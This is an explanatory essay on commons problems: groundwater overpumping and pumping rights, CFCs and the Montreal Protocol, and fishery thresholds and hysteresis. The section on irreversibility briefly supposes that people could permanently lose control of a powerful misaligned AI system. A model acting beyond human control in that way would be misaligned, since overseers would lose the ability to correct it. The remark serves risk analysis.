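At a discount rate of 5%, the water table settles 4 metres higher with a manager than without one. Pumping 2 million cubic metres a year then costs $4,800 less, or $48 less per farm, which would barely cover the cost of meetings to manage the pumping. Most of that saving would take decades to arrive.

With ten times as much recharge and the same storage, the gap would be 40 metres. The farms would also eventually pump ten times as much water, so the yearly saving would be a hundred times larger. The Gisser-Sánchez result is therefore most plausible for an aquifer that stores a lot of water and refills slowly.

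It also depends on the aquifer being deep enough for rising costs to stop the farms before they reach the bottom. Otherwise, they lose the reserve that would have carried them through a drought, and their pumps slow down well before the aquifer is empty. The simple model also has one flat water table, whereas in a real aquifer a cluster of wells can lower the water under its closest neighbours much more than it lowers the average level.

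Other critics have questioned the costs and benefits in the model. Koundouri's *Potential for groundwater management* traces the result mainly to very steep marginal benefit curves, meaning that farmers barely change their water use when its cost changes. A manager and unregulated farmers will then pump similar amounts. *Is the Gisser and Sanchez model too simple* questions the assumption that pumping costs rise linearly with depth, and notes that the model omits the benefits of water left in the ground.

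Some of those benefits appear in rivers and wetlands, which groundwater often feeds. Esteban and Albiac point out in *Groundwater and ecosystems damages* that the original result ignores ecosystems that depend on an aquifer. The hydrologist Marc Bierkens and his team added rivers and environmental damage to the model and applied it to the world's major groundwater irrigation areas. In most of them, controlled depletion produced greater benefits than unregulated competition, according to Utrecht University's *Optimal groundwater pumping strategies that include surface water*.

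Gisser and Sánchez's result is weakest where energy is free, because it relies on rising costs to slow pumping, and a subsidy that holds the farmer's cost constant removes that effect.

### How much overpumping costs worldwide

Greaney, Shapiro and Wagner (2026), in *Are We Consuming Too Much Groundwater?*, made a similar comparison for many of the world's roughly 3,400 aquifers, using a model in which an aquifer can run dry. They used satellite measurements of gravity to track changes in water storage, and estimated what the water earns on farms and what it costs to pump. From these, they calculated how impatient a single owner would have to be to pump as much as farmers do.

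For California's Central Valley, this imaginary owner would value a dollar of next year's profit at 89 cents today. Greaney and colleagues used two benchmarks for how patient a sensible owner would be. The first averages about 95 cents and is based on people's preferences and expected economic growth. The second is 98 cents and is based on safe long-term interest rates. The model would also produce the 89-cent figure if patient farmers acted as though 41% of their future pumping costs depended on other people's pumping.

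Farmers are overpumping 61% of aquifers by the first benchmark and 79% by the second. Yet the estimated loss is only 2.6% of the aquifers' total value, which partly supports Gisser and Sánchez. But that figure is an average, and some aquifers lose more than 10%. The total loss still comes to trillions of dollars because the aquifers are worth so much. Discounting distant losses also keeps the figure low.

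Greaney and colleagues also found that most farmers stop pumping while another cubic metre of water would still earn more than it costs to lift. They infer that farmers are taking future costs into account, perhaps through informal local rules of the kind Elinor Ostrom described. This may overstate farmers' foresight, because a farmer with a small pump or only six hours of electricity a day would also stop early, even without considering the future.

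The calculation counts only the higher cost of pumping water later, so it omits damage to rivers. It also treats each aquifer as a single tank. Its pumping forecasts closely matched satellite data over seven years, but most of the estimated losses would occur much later.

The choice of policy matters more than the small average loss suggests. If farmers kept pumping at today's rate whatever happened to the water table, as they might if governments held their costs down, they would eventually empty 30.8% of aquifers. Holding every aquifer at its present level would empty none, but would be worse than the best plan, because most water tables are already low enough to be worth raising.

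### Pumping rights in the Mojave Desert

A court ended open access to most of the Mojave aquifer in 1996, after a lawsuit that began in 1990. Each user received a permanent right to a share of the pumping, based on what they had pumped between 1986 and 1990. The total allowance shrinks over time, and users can sell or lease their rights to others in the same part of the basin, including towns.

The rights cover only part of the aquifer. Their boundary follows the edge of a river's drainage area and the straight borders of a water agency's territory, which have little to do with the water underground. Ayres and colleagues could therefore compare the value of farmland just inside the boundary with that of farmland just outside it, above the same water. Land values should reflect all the profit buyers expect from the land, including profit from its water.

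Land just inside the boundary was worth 219% more than land just outside, or about $26,500 more per parcel, compared with an average of $12,100 for a parcel outside. The 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 918%, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. The researchers found no such jump at false boundaries 3, 6 and 9 kilometres to either side.

A smaller jump in land values at the boundary was already present in the late 1970s, though it could have been chance. If it was real, landowners may have been expecting pumping rights, which the water agency had first tried to introduce in 1966, or the land inside the boundary may always have been somewhat better. After subtracting the early jump, land inside would still be worth about twice as much as land outside, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

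Ayres and colleagues estimate the gain across all farmland at $350 million, a 40% rise in value. A rougher estimate for towns brings the total to between $422 million and $481 million, while the system cost $40 million to set up. These figures leave out any benefit from a higher water table, because the water table is the same height on both sides of the boundary.

This seems to conflict with Gisser and Sánchez's finding. Part of the explanation is that they asked how fast people should pump, whereas the Mojave market also changed who uses the water. Land values rose far more in the south, where growing towns can buy rights from alfalfa farmers, than in the north, where the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. Ayres and colleagues calculate that trading accounts for at most 39% of the benefit, but they consider that figure highly uncertain.

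The water table's decline slowed in about 1993, when most users first accepted limits on pumping. It might have levelled off anyway as pumping became more expensive. Since 1993, landowners have drilled more wells just outside the boundary than just inside it. Ayres and colleagues think water saved inside is seeping out and making those wells cheaper to run, although the limits would also make drilling inside less attractive. The steady trade in pumping rights is better evidence that the limits work, because nobody would pay for a right to pump if the limits were not restricting their pumping.

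The researchers acknowledged in UC Santa Barbara's *A System for Success* that the study did not examine who gained. Basing rights on past use rewarded whoever had pumped most. But farmers who can sell what they save have less reason to fight a limit, and an agreement that covers nearly all users may be impossible without those farmers.

### Where water tables are falling and rising

*Rapid groundwater decline and some cases of recovery in aquifers globally* (Jasechko, Seybold and colleagues, 2024) compiles groundwater-level measurements from about 170,000 monitoring wells in more than 40 countries that together account for about three-quarters of the world's groundwater pumping. It calculates the trend in each well since 2000 and takes the median for each of 1,693 aquifer systems.

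The water table was falling by more than 10 centimetres a year in 36% of these aquifer systems, and by more than half a metre a year in 12%. It was rising by more than 10 centimetres a year in only 6%. Rapid declines were most common under farmland in dry climates and almost absent in humid climates.

For 542 systems, Jasechko and colleagues could also compare the trend since 2000 with the trend in the two decades before.

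| Water table, 1980–2000 | Water table, 2000–2022 | Share of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Falling faster | 30% |
| Falling | Falling more slowly | 20% |
| Falling | Rising | 16% |
| Rising | Falling | 21% |
| Rising | Rising | 13% |

If the changes had been random, only about 12.5% of systems would have shown a faster decline. Lower rainfall probably contributed along with pumping, because more than 80% of the systems with a faster decline also had less rain after 2000. Dry years reduce recharge and lead farmers to pump more.

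Recoveries usually followed a deliberate change. In Bangkok, the government licensed wells and charged fees for pumping, which put a price on the water itself, and the water table began to rise. A basin in Iran recovered after engineers brought in water from a dam, and managers near Tucson, Arizona, refilled an aquifer. In Union County, Arkansas, where factories switched to river water, the water level in part of the aquifer is 36 metres higher than in 2004, according to Scientific American's *Groundwater Is Declining Globally, but There Are Hopeful Exceptions*. Several of these remedies need spare water from elsewhere, which is scarce in the driest regions.

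Recovery is also slow. Where the water table is rising, it gains an average of 5 centimetres a year, while falling ones lose 20.

The wells are not a random sample, and many countries publish no data. Some wells may also have dropped out of the record because they ran dry, which would hide some of the worst declines. A stable water table can also be misleading, because a river may be leaking into the aquifer and replacing what people pump. Well levels can then hide the river's decline, much as healthy-looking catch rates hid the decline of northern cod.

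Reports from 2026 suggest the situation has not improved. Down To Earth's *India’s groundwater in persistent decline, warns UN report* (2026) describes the World Meteorological Organization's latest global assessment, which found several years of depletion in India and excessive pumping in the north. Punjabi Jagran's *ਭਾਰਤ 'ਚ ਤੇਜ਼ੀ ਨਾਲ ਘਟ ਰਿਹਾ ਧਰਤੀ ਹੇਠਲਾ ਪਾਣੀ* (2026) reports that levels were outside the normal range at 65% of the world's groundwater monitoring stations, though that could include unusually high levels.

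*NE groundwater levels continue to decline amid drought* (Western Livestock Journal, 2026) reported that water tables in Nebraska, which lies over part of the High Plains aquifer, kept falling in 2025 after several years of drought. A single dry spell is weak evidence of a long-term trend, but drought is when farmers most need the water they have saved.

### What refills and what does not

Most aquifers will refill if people pump less than the recharge for long enough. In the 100-farm example, a water table that had fallen by 30 metres would take 150 years to recover even if every farm stopped pumping. Aquifers in wet regions recover much faster. In some confined aquifers, where a layer of clay or rock keeps the water under pressure, levels can rise quickly once pumping slows.

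Pumping can permanently reduce the space an aquifer has for storing water. Water pressure helps to hold apart the grains in layers of clay. When pumping lowers the pressure far enough, the grains pack more tightly and the land above sinks. Near Mendota, in California's Central Valley, the ground sank by more than 8 metres between 1925 and 1977. Sinking land cracks canals, roads and well casings, and people who never pumped water pay for many of the repairs.

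Raising the water table again does not push the compacted clay grains apart. *California's Drought Has Now Caused Irreversible Damage to a Crucial Aquifer* (Nield, 2026) describes a recent loss of storage capacity of this kind. Wells draw mainly on sand and gravel, which compact much less, so an aquifer can lose some of its capacity and still be useful. But the farmer's energy bill does not include the cost of compaction, and the simple Gisser-Sánchez model also omits it.

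Near coasts, pumping can draw in seawater. Fresh water floats on the denser salt water underground, and for every metre of fresh water above sea level, roughly 40 metres lie below it. Lowering the water table by one metre can therefore let the salt water eventually rise by about 40 metres. A little salt makes a well useless for drinking and for most crops. Fresh water can slowly flush the salt out, but this may take decades or centuries, so the loss can be effectively permanent for the people who depend on the well.

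Much of the groundwater Saudi Arabia pumps fell as rain thousands of years ago, when the climate was wetter, and almost nothing replaces it today. Farmers who use this fossil water are mining it. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since water left in the ground forever benefits nobody. But a farmer who shares a fossil aquifer can't set the rate of depletion alone, as the owner of a copper mine can, and most of the water spread on fields evaporates. Cities can use desalinated seawater instead, but it costs too much for most irrigation.

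## Ozone depletion: a harm with no market price

A farmer who overpumps an aquifer pays a little more to lift the water, but neither the companies that sold ozone-destroying gases nor their customers paid anything extra as the ozone layer thinned. Governments still ended almost all production of the worst gases within about 25 years of agreeing to act. People can therefore correct a worldwide harm without a market price, although in this case they had several advantages.

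### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts.

Chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, around 1928. They were meant to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if the refrigerator leaked. CFCs were cheap, nonflammable and hardly toxic. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) lists air conditioning, firefighting foam and hairspray among the other uses of ozone-depleting chemicals. Manufacturers also used CFCs to make plastic foam and clean circuit boards.

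CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and rain does not wash them out. Over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule in one reaction, and a second reaction frees the chlorine atom to destroy another. A single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound and leaves the stratosphere.

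CFCs also last a long time. The average molecule of CFC-12, once the usual refrigerant in cars and refrigerators, survives for about a century. If all emissions stopped today, about 60% of the CFC-12 now in the air would still be there in 50 years.

### Why no price could respond

The price of CFCs reflected the cost of making them, not the state of the ozone layer. Nobody owned the stratosphere or could charge companies for polluting it. Ozone depletion met only the last of the five conditions that help copper prices correct a shortage. The damage could be undone, but that would take decades.

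Suppose a refrigerator contains 200 grams of a CFC that costs $1.50 a kilogram, and a harmless substitute costs $7.50. Switching adds $1.20 to the refrigerator's cost, which a buyer would hardly notice. But the manufacturer must also redesign the compressor and find a new lubricant, and it can't charge the rest of the world for the ozone it saves. The ozone layer is a public good, so even customers who care about it can leave others to pay for protecting it.

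Ronald Coase's solution, a bargain between those who cause a harm and those who suffer it, was also impossible, because the victims included everyone on earth and many people not yet born. But the producers were only a few dozen chemical companies, so the industry was later much easier to regulate than a fishery with thousands of boats.

### From a calculation to a hole

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory. He and his colleagues wrote in 1973 that the presence of these gases was "no conceivable hazard". Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, wondered where the gases eventually went. The air seemed to hold roughly all the CFCs ever made, so nothing near the ground was removing them. Molina and Rowland concluded in *Nature* in 1974 that the gases must break up in the stratosphere and release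 chlorine that destroys ozone.

Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. Forecasts depended on computer models and laboratory measurements of how fast dozens of reactions ran, and they changed as the measurements improved. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone. By 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2% to 4%, which gave officials who followed the science closely good reason to become less worried.

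Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in 1985 that about a third of the ozone above their station at Halley Bay was disappearing each spring. The October average had fallen from around 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. A hundred Dobson units would form a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level (NOAA, 2026). Scientists now define the ozone hole as the area with less than 220 units (Kovac, 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing, but extreme weather*).

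The models had missed the hole because they included only reactions between gases. The UN's Ozone Secretariat explains that in the Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Most chlorine there is normally held in compounds that are harmless to ozone. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, those compounds react with each other and release chlorine in a form that sunlight splits into atoms in spring. Further reactions between chlorine compounds allow ozone destruction to continue at heights where the second reaction above is too slow to matter.

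An American satellite had also recorded the low values. NASA's software flagged readings below 180 units as suspect because nobody had ever seen ozone that low. The scientists checked the flagged readings against data from a station at the South Pole, which wrongly showed normal levels. They were still investigating the discrepancy when the British article appeared. As with northern cod, people had data showing the problem but trusted a more reassuring figure. Farman's group was luckier because it had used the same simple method in the same place since 1957.

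Scientists disagreed about whether CFCs had caused the hole. Some suggested that changing winds were bringing in air with little ozone, and others blamed the solar cycle. In August and September 1987, NASA flew a research aircraft from Chile into the vortex to test these ideas. The instruments found much less ozone where there was much more chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above), a pattern that was hard to explain by winds or the solar cycle.

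### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two weeks before NASA announced the first results of those flights. They agreed to act while the cause of the hole was still in dispute, relying mostly on the general theory that chlorine destroys ozone.

The first version of the treaty required rich countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Chlorine would still have built up, because the gases last so long. But the treaty also obliged governments to review the limits as the science changed, and it let them tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without a new round of ratification. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

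Poorer countries used little CFC in the 1980s, but hundreds of millions of people in China and India did not yet own a refrigerator. If those two countries had stayed out of the Protocol, growth in their CFC use could have offset much of the cut elsewhere. The Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 governments added a Multilateral Fund to cover the additional cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Poorer countries had to end most CFC production and use by 2010.

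The fund still operates. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of its projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 governments agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years.

The Protocol also barred members from buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty and, later, from selling CFCs to them. Members agreed to stop importing refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from those countries as well. Without these rules, a company could have moved its factory to a country outside the treaty and sold the same goods to its old customers. The rules also meant that each new member left the remaining outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. Every country eventually ratified the treaty, a result that WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term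 recovery trend* describes as rare.

### Substitutes that sold themselves and substitutes that needed a law

People found substitutes for CFCs, as Julian Simon would have expected. But how far they would have done so without regulation depends on the product.

CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans. Propane and butane were flammable, but they could push deodorant out of a can just as well and were cheaper. After Molina and Rowland's article, many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and the manufacturer S.C. Johnson gave up the gases in 1975. By the time the United States banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978, public worry and the ease of switching to a cheaper propellant had helped move much of the market away from them.

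That success did not spread to other uses. World production of CFCs fell for some years after 1974 but grew again in the 1980s, as people bought more air conditioners, foam and electronics. Buyers of those products could not easily tell which gases a factory had used, and alternatives to CFCs cost more or did not yet exist.

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in the 1970s to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It began looking for substitutes, then cut back the search around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The company had identified several promising compounds, but they would cost more than CFCs, and customers had no reason to pay the difference. In 1986 DuPont supported an international limit and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

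DuPont still resisted a complete phase-out. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Some historians think DuPont was keeping its promise to act on the evidence, while others suspect that it wanted to sell patented substitutes at higher prices. The timing suggests that the panel's findings affected when DuPont acted. But the company had little to lose, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and the Protocol had already made a market for replacements likely. A smaller company that made only CFCs might have kept resisting despite the same findings.

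The United States also created the price signal that the market lacked. From January 1990, Congress taxed ozone-depleting chemicals in proportion to the damage each could do, much as Arthur Pigou had recommended for harmful activities. The tax on the most common CFCs began at about $3 a kilogram ($1.37 a pound) and reached nearly $12 in 1995. In the refrigerator example, the first rate raises the cost of the CFC from $1.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, which is still less than the cost of the substitute. At the 1995 rate, the CFC costs over $13 a kilogram and the substitute is cheaper.

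It is hard to say how much the tax achieved, because companies also faced falling production limits and knew that a ban was coming. Those limits would have raised prices anyway, and without a tax the extra money would have gone to the producers that held production permits. American companies produced less CFC in the early 1990s than the law allowed, which suggests that the tax mattered. The high price also encouraged people to recover CFCs from old equipment, but it made smuggling profitable too, and criminals brought CFC-12 into the country to refill car air conditioners.

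Some substitutes saved money. Electronics companies that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs learned to use water, or changed the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. These savings had been available earlier, but few engineers had looked for them while CFCs were cheap and legal. This partly supports Simon's view that scarcity leads people to useful discoveries, but in this case a government had to create the scarcity.

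Regulation can also leave some harms uncorrected. Many companies first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none. HFCs are very powerful greenhouse gases, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), but the first rules covered only damage to ozone and gave companies no reason to avoid them. Governments extended the treaty to HFCs in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment, and world HFC production peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

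### Why agreement was unusually easy

The Protocol may have succeeded more because of the nature of the problem than because of the diplomats' skill. The economist Scott Barrett made this case in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed it in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Both drew on estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prepared around the time of the negotiations, shown in the table in billions of 1985 dollars.

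| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All members follow the Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, many of them among people who had not yet been born. As the first row shows, the United States would have gained about $65 for each dollar it spent even if every other country had done nothing, whereas a country that acts alone on a shared problem typically gets back less than it spends.

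The EPA's exact figures are unreliable, because it had to guess at skin cancer rates far into the next century and put a dollar value on each life. But even if it had overstated the benefits fifty times over, the benefits to the United States of acting alone would still have exceeded the costs. Sunstein thinks these calculations helped to persuade the Reagan administration, which generally disliked environmental regulation and included officials who opposed the treaty.

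The argument works less well for other countries. The European Community, whose companies exported CFCs, at first wanted only a limit on growth. Most people in India have darker skin, which lowers their risk of skin cancer, and many needed refrigeration more urgently than people in rich countries did. For governments in that position, joining may not have been worthwhile without the fund and the trade rules. Barrett gives these a larger role than Sunstein does. He argues that trade restrictions made it costly to stay outside once enough countries had joined, and that the threat to impose them was credible because members would lose little by carrying it out.

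The low cost was also partly a result of earlier choices. DuPont's research in the 1970s, when it feared regulation, had given it a head start. Agreement still took 13 years from Molina and Rowland's article. The benefits the EPA estimated mattered only to people who believed the theory, and before 1985 the forecasts were becoming milder. Once governments accepted the danger, the wide gap between benefits and costs made cooperation much easier. Agreements among AI developers may not have this advantage.

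### The world without controls

In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues published the best-known estimate of what the treaty prevented, *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They used a computer model in which chemistry, winds and temperature affect one another, and assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years.

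In this simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The Antarctic hole lasted all year, and a similar one opened over the Arctic. In the 2050s, the lower stratosphere over the tropics became cold enough for the reactions that had caused the Antarctic hole, and ozone there collapsed within a few years. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

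The physics behind these results is much better established than the assumption that nobody would react, and that chemical companies would keep expanding production for decades while skin cancer rose and crops failed. The EPA's figures imply that the United States would have gained from cutting its CFC use even if no other country did, and some countries had already banned CFC sprays before 1987. A more realistic alternative to the Protocol is a slower and patchier response. That would still have allowed lasting harm, since CFCs released before people acted would have stayed in the air for most of a century. But the treaty probably prevented less harm than the simulation suggests, because the simulation assumes no controls at all.

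### Catching an illegal source of CFC-11

By 2010 almost every country had reported that it no longer made CFC-11, which foam manufacturers had used to blow bubbles in insulation. The amount in the air should then have fallen a little faster each year. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and traced at least part of the increase to eastern Asia.

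The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global rise to eastern China, much of it to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China's government increased inspections and prosecutions, and by 2019 world emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

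The cheating was profitable, and official reports had shown nothing wrong. People caught the cheaters by measuring the air. This took some luck, because a factory far from any monitoring station would have been much harder to find.

That independent check is becoming weaker. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) describes a WMO warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. The Ozone Secretariat reported that governments at the November 2026 meeting discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on terms for the host countries. They also failed to agree on further measures against illegal trade. There is already another discrepancy to explain, since the atmosphere contains more of the greenhouse gas HFC-23 than reported emissions can account for.

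### When the ozone layer will recover

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO reports that the concentration of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole.

The hole still varies a great deal from year to year. In 2025 it was one of the weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone loss more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). In 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA attributes the change to an unusually strong polar vortex. Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been another 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. Steinbrecht (2026)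 notes that the slow decline in these chemicals has had little effect on yearly swings in ozone, so the size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence about the recovery.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of ozone depletion every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries kept to their policies. The next edition may revise those dates. Its executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

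An exemption in the Protocol could delay recovery. Negotiators left out ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because they expected only about 0.5% to escape and thought production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Communications* which found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes. The researchers calculate that emissions at that rate would delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. That date is not directly comparable with WMO's 2040, because the study seems to measure when chlorine and bromine fall to their 1980 levels, whereas WMO's date is for ozone itself. Governments could shorten the delay by making factories leak less or by ending the exemption where substitutes exist.

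## Thresholds and irreversibility

The ozone layer is recovering because chlorine slowly leaves the stratosphere once people stop adding more. Other systems stay damaged after people remove the cause, and some losses are permanent. A late correction can still do a lot of good for a problem like ozone depletion, but not for a loss that is already permanent.

### Slow, costly and permanent damage

A threshold is a level of pressure or depletion beyond which each further increase changes a system much more. A lake may stay clear for years while fertiliser washes into it, then turn murky as algae take over. *Thresholds of biodiversity and ecosystem function in a forest ecosystem undergoing dieback* defines ecological thresholds as "points or zones" of relatively rapid change, so a threshold can be a range rather than a sharp line. Some ecologists use a narrower definition. In *Resilience and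 Resource Management*, a threshold is the boundary between two states that can each persist under the same outside conditions.

A lake with two such states can show hysteresis, which means that nutrients must fall well below the level that triggered the change before the lake recovers. Suppose algae take over when nutrients reach 100 units. Cutting nutrients to 99 may not clear the water, because the plants that used to hold the mud in place cannot regrow in the dark. People might have to cut nutrients to 50 before the lake clears.

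A change is irreversible if the earlier state can't be restored on any timescale that matters to the decision. The lake's murkiness is reversible if somebody can get nutrients down to 50. A loss can also be irreversible without any threshold, as when farmers gradually drain fossil groundwater.

Whether damage counts as irreversible depends on the timescale in the definition. An aquifer that refills in 300 years recovers on a geological timescale, but not within the lifetimes of the farmers who depend on it. Irreversible damage also differs from damage that is expensive to repair, because people can weigh the cost of a repair against its benefits. They have no such choice with an extinct species, and they might have no way to regain control of a powerful misaligned AI system once they had lost it.

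The table applies these distinctions to the four cases. Groundwater has two rows because the same pump can do two kinds of damage.

| Case | Is there a threshold? | Can people undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Northern cod | Probably, but scientists disagree about where | Yes, but slowly and at great cost |
| Hunted species | Often, a minimum viable population | Yes while enough animals remain, but not after extinction |
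| Groundwater: water level | Usually not | Yes where rain refills the aquifer, in years to centuries |
| Groundwater: storage space in clay | Yes, the pressure at which the grains pack together | No |
| Ozone layer | Yes, the temperature at which polar clouds form | Yes, over several decades |

### How a safe quota can destroy a stock

The fish stock from the Gordon-Schaefer example grows by 0.5 × S × (1 − S/1,000) a year, where S is the stock in thousands of tonnes. Suppose a regulator sets a fixed quota of 120,000 tonnes a year and the fleet always catches all of it.

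| Stock | Yearly growth | Change under a quota of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 105 | −15 |
| 600 | 120 | 0 |
| 500 | 125 | +5 |
| 400 | 120 | 0 |
| 380 | 118 | −2 |
| 300 | 105 | −15 |
| 200 | 80 | −40 |

Growth equals the quota at two stock sizes, 400 and 600. A stock above 600 shrinks to 600, and one between 400 and 600 grows to 600, so the quota seems safe as long as the stock stays above 400. A stock below 400 adds fewer fish than the fleet takes. As it shrinks, its growth falls further, so it keeps shrinking until no fish are left. The threshold is therefore 400, though nothing unusual happens to the fish when the stock reaches that size.

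A quota of exactly 125 leaves no safety margin, because the two sizes merge at 500. Any quota above 125 exceeds the most the stock can grow in a year, so it eventually destroys the stock, whatever its starting size. With a quota of 130, an untouched stock of 1,000 lasts about 55 years.

Now suppose scientists estimate the stock at 600 thousand tonnes when it is 380 thousand. A quota of 120 thousand looks exactly sustainable, and the shortfall is at first only about 2 thousand tonnes a year, far too little for a survey to detect. If the regulator keeps the quota, the stock falls to about 340 thousand tonnes after ten years and 133 thousand after twenty, and is gone two years later. Boats land 120 thousand tonnes in every year but the last, so buyers see no scarcity that would raise the price.

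Real fishery landings sometimes drop suddenly to zero after years of apparent stability. *Sustainable fishing harvest rates for fluctuating fish and invertebrate stocks* describes a study by Mullon and colleagues of 1,519 landings records, which included 366 collapses, and this was one of the three patterns they found.

A mistake about growth can be as dangerous as a mistake about the size of the stock. If the growth rate is 0.47 instead of 0.5, the stock can never add more than 117.5 thousand tonnes a year. A quota of 120 thousand tonnes will then eventually destroy it, even if scientists have measured its size correctly.

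The example also shows hysteresis. Suppose the stock is at 600 and the regulator gives in to pressure and raises the quota from 120 to 140. After ten years the stock has fallen to 437, and it will climb back to 600 if the regulator returns the quota to 120. After fifteen years it has fallen to 335 and will keep shrinking even at a quota of 120. The regulator must then cut the quota below 111 for the stock to grow.

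Even then the damage is reversible. If the regulator closes the fishery when the stock is at 335, the stock passes 400 within a year and 600 within three. The loss becomes irreversible only when the fish are gone. Northern cod took much longer to recover than the stock in this example, partly because many cod kept dying after most fishing had stopped.

### Good years and bad years

In a real fishery, growth varies from year to year, so a stock can cross a threshold even if nobody has made a mistake. QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, a lesson from an online economics course, adds this variation to the model by multiplying each year's growth by a random number, which usually keeps growth within about 15% of its normal value. It then simulates 2,000 fisheries for 100 years, each starting at half its natural stock.

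When the quota was fixed at the maximum sustainable yield, 68.5% of the fisheries collapsed. None collapsed when the fleet took a quarter of the stock each year, although the two rules give the same catch when conditions are steady. Taking a fixed share lowers the catch after a bad year, which gives the fish a chance to recover, while a fixed quota takes the same tonnage from a smaller stock. This is a severe test of quotas, because a quota set at the maximum leaves no margin.

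The safer, proportional rule works only if the regulator notices when the stock shrinks. Canada used a proportional rule for northern cod, but the stock estimates stayed too high, so for much of the 1980s the rule worked like a fixed quota.

Stocks also recover more slowly from a shock as fishing approaches the maximum, which Beddington and May noted in an analysis of similar models. In the example, a quota of 80 holds the stock at 800, and a small shortfall shrinks by about 30% a year. With a quota of 120 it shrinks by only 10% a year, and at 125 the stock does not recover from a shortfall. Scientists hope to use slowing recovery as an early warning that a system is close to a threshold, but they need long and accurate records to detect it, and a sudden shock can push the system past the threshold before they do.

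Early action can work well. QuantEcon gives the example of lingcod off the American Pacific coast, which fell in 1993 to about 27% of the stock that would support the maximum yield. Regulators declared it overfished in 1999 and cut catches sharply. By 2004 the stock was back above the maximum-yield level. The recovery was partly luck, because an unusually large number of young fish survived in 1999.

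*Regime shift dynamics, tipping points and the success of fisheries management* compared the decline of North Sea fish stocks under heavy fishing with their path after fishing eased, to test for hysteresis. The relationship between fishing and spawning stock changed abruptly at least once in every stock examined. After fishing eased, herring numbers no longer moved with fishing pressure.

A broader comparison of 54 stocks, *Large biomass reduction effect on the relative role of climate*, found that fish often respond differently to their environment after a collapse. Recovery plans based on how a stock behaved when it was healthy may therefore be mistaken. But the stocks varied so much that the researchers drew no general rule. A changed response also doesn't prove hysteresis, since the sea may have changed in the meantime.

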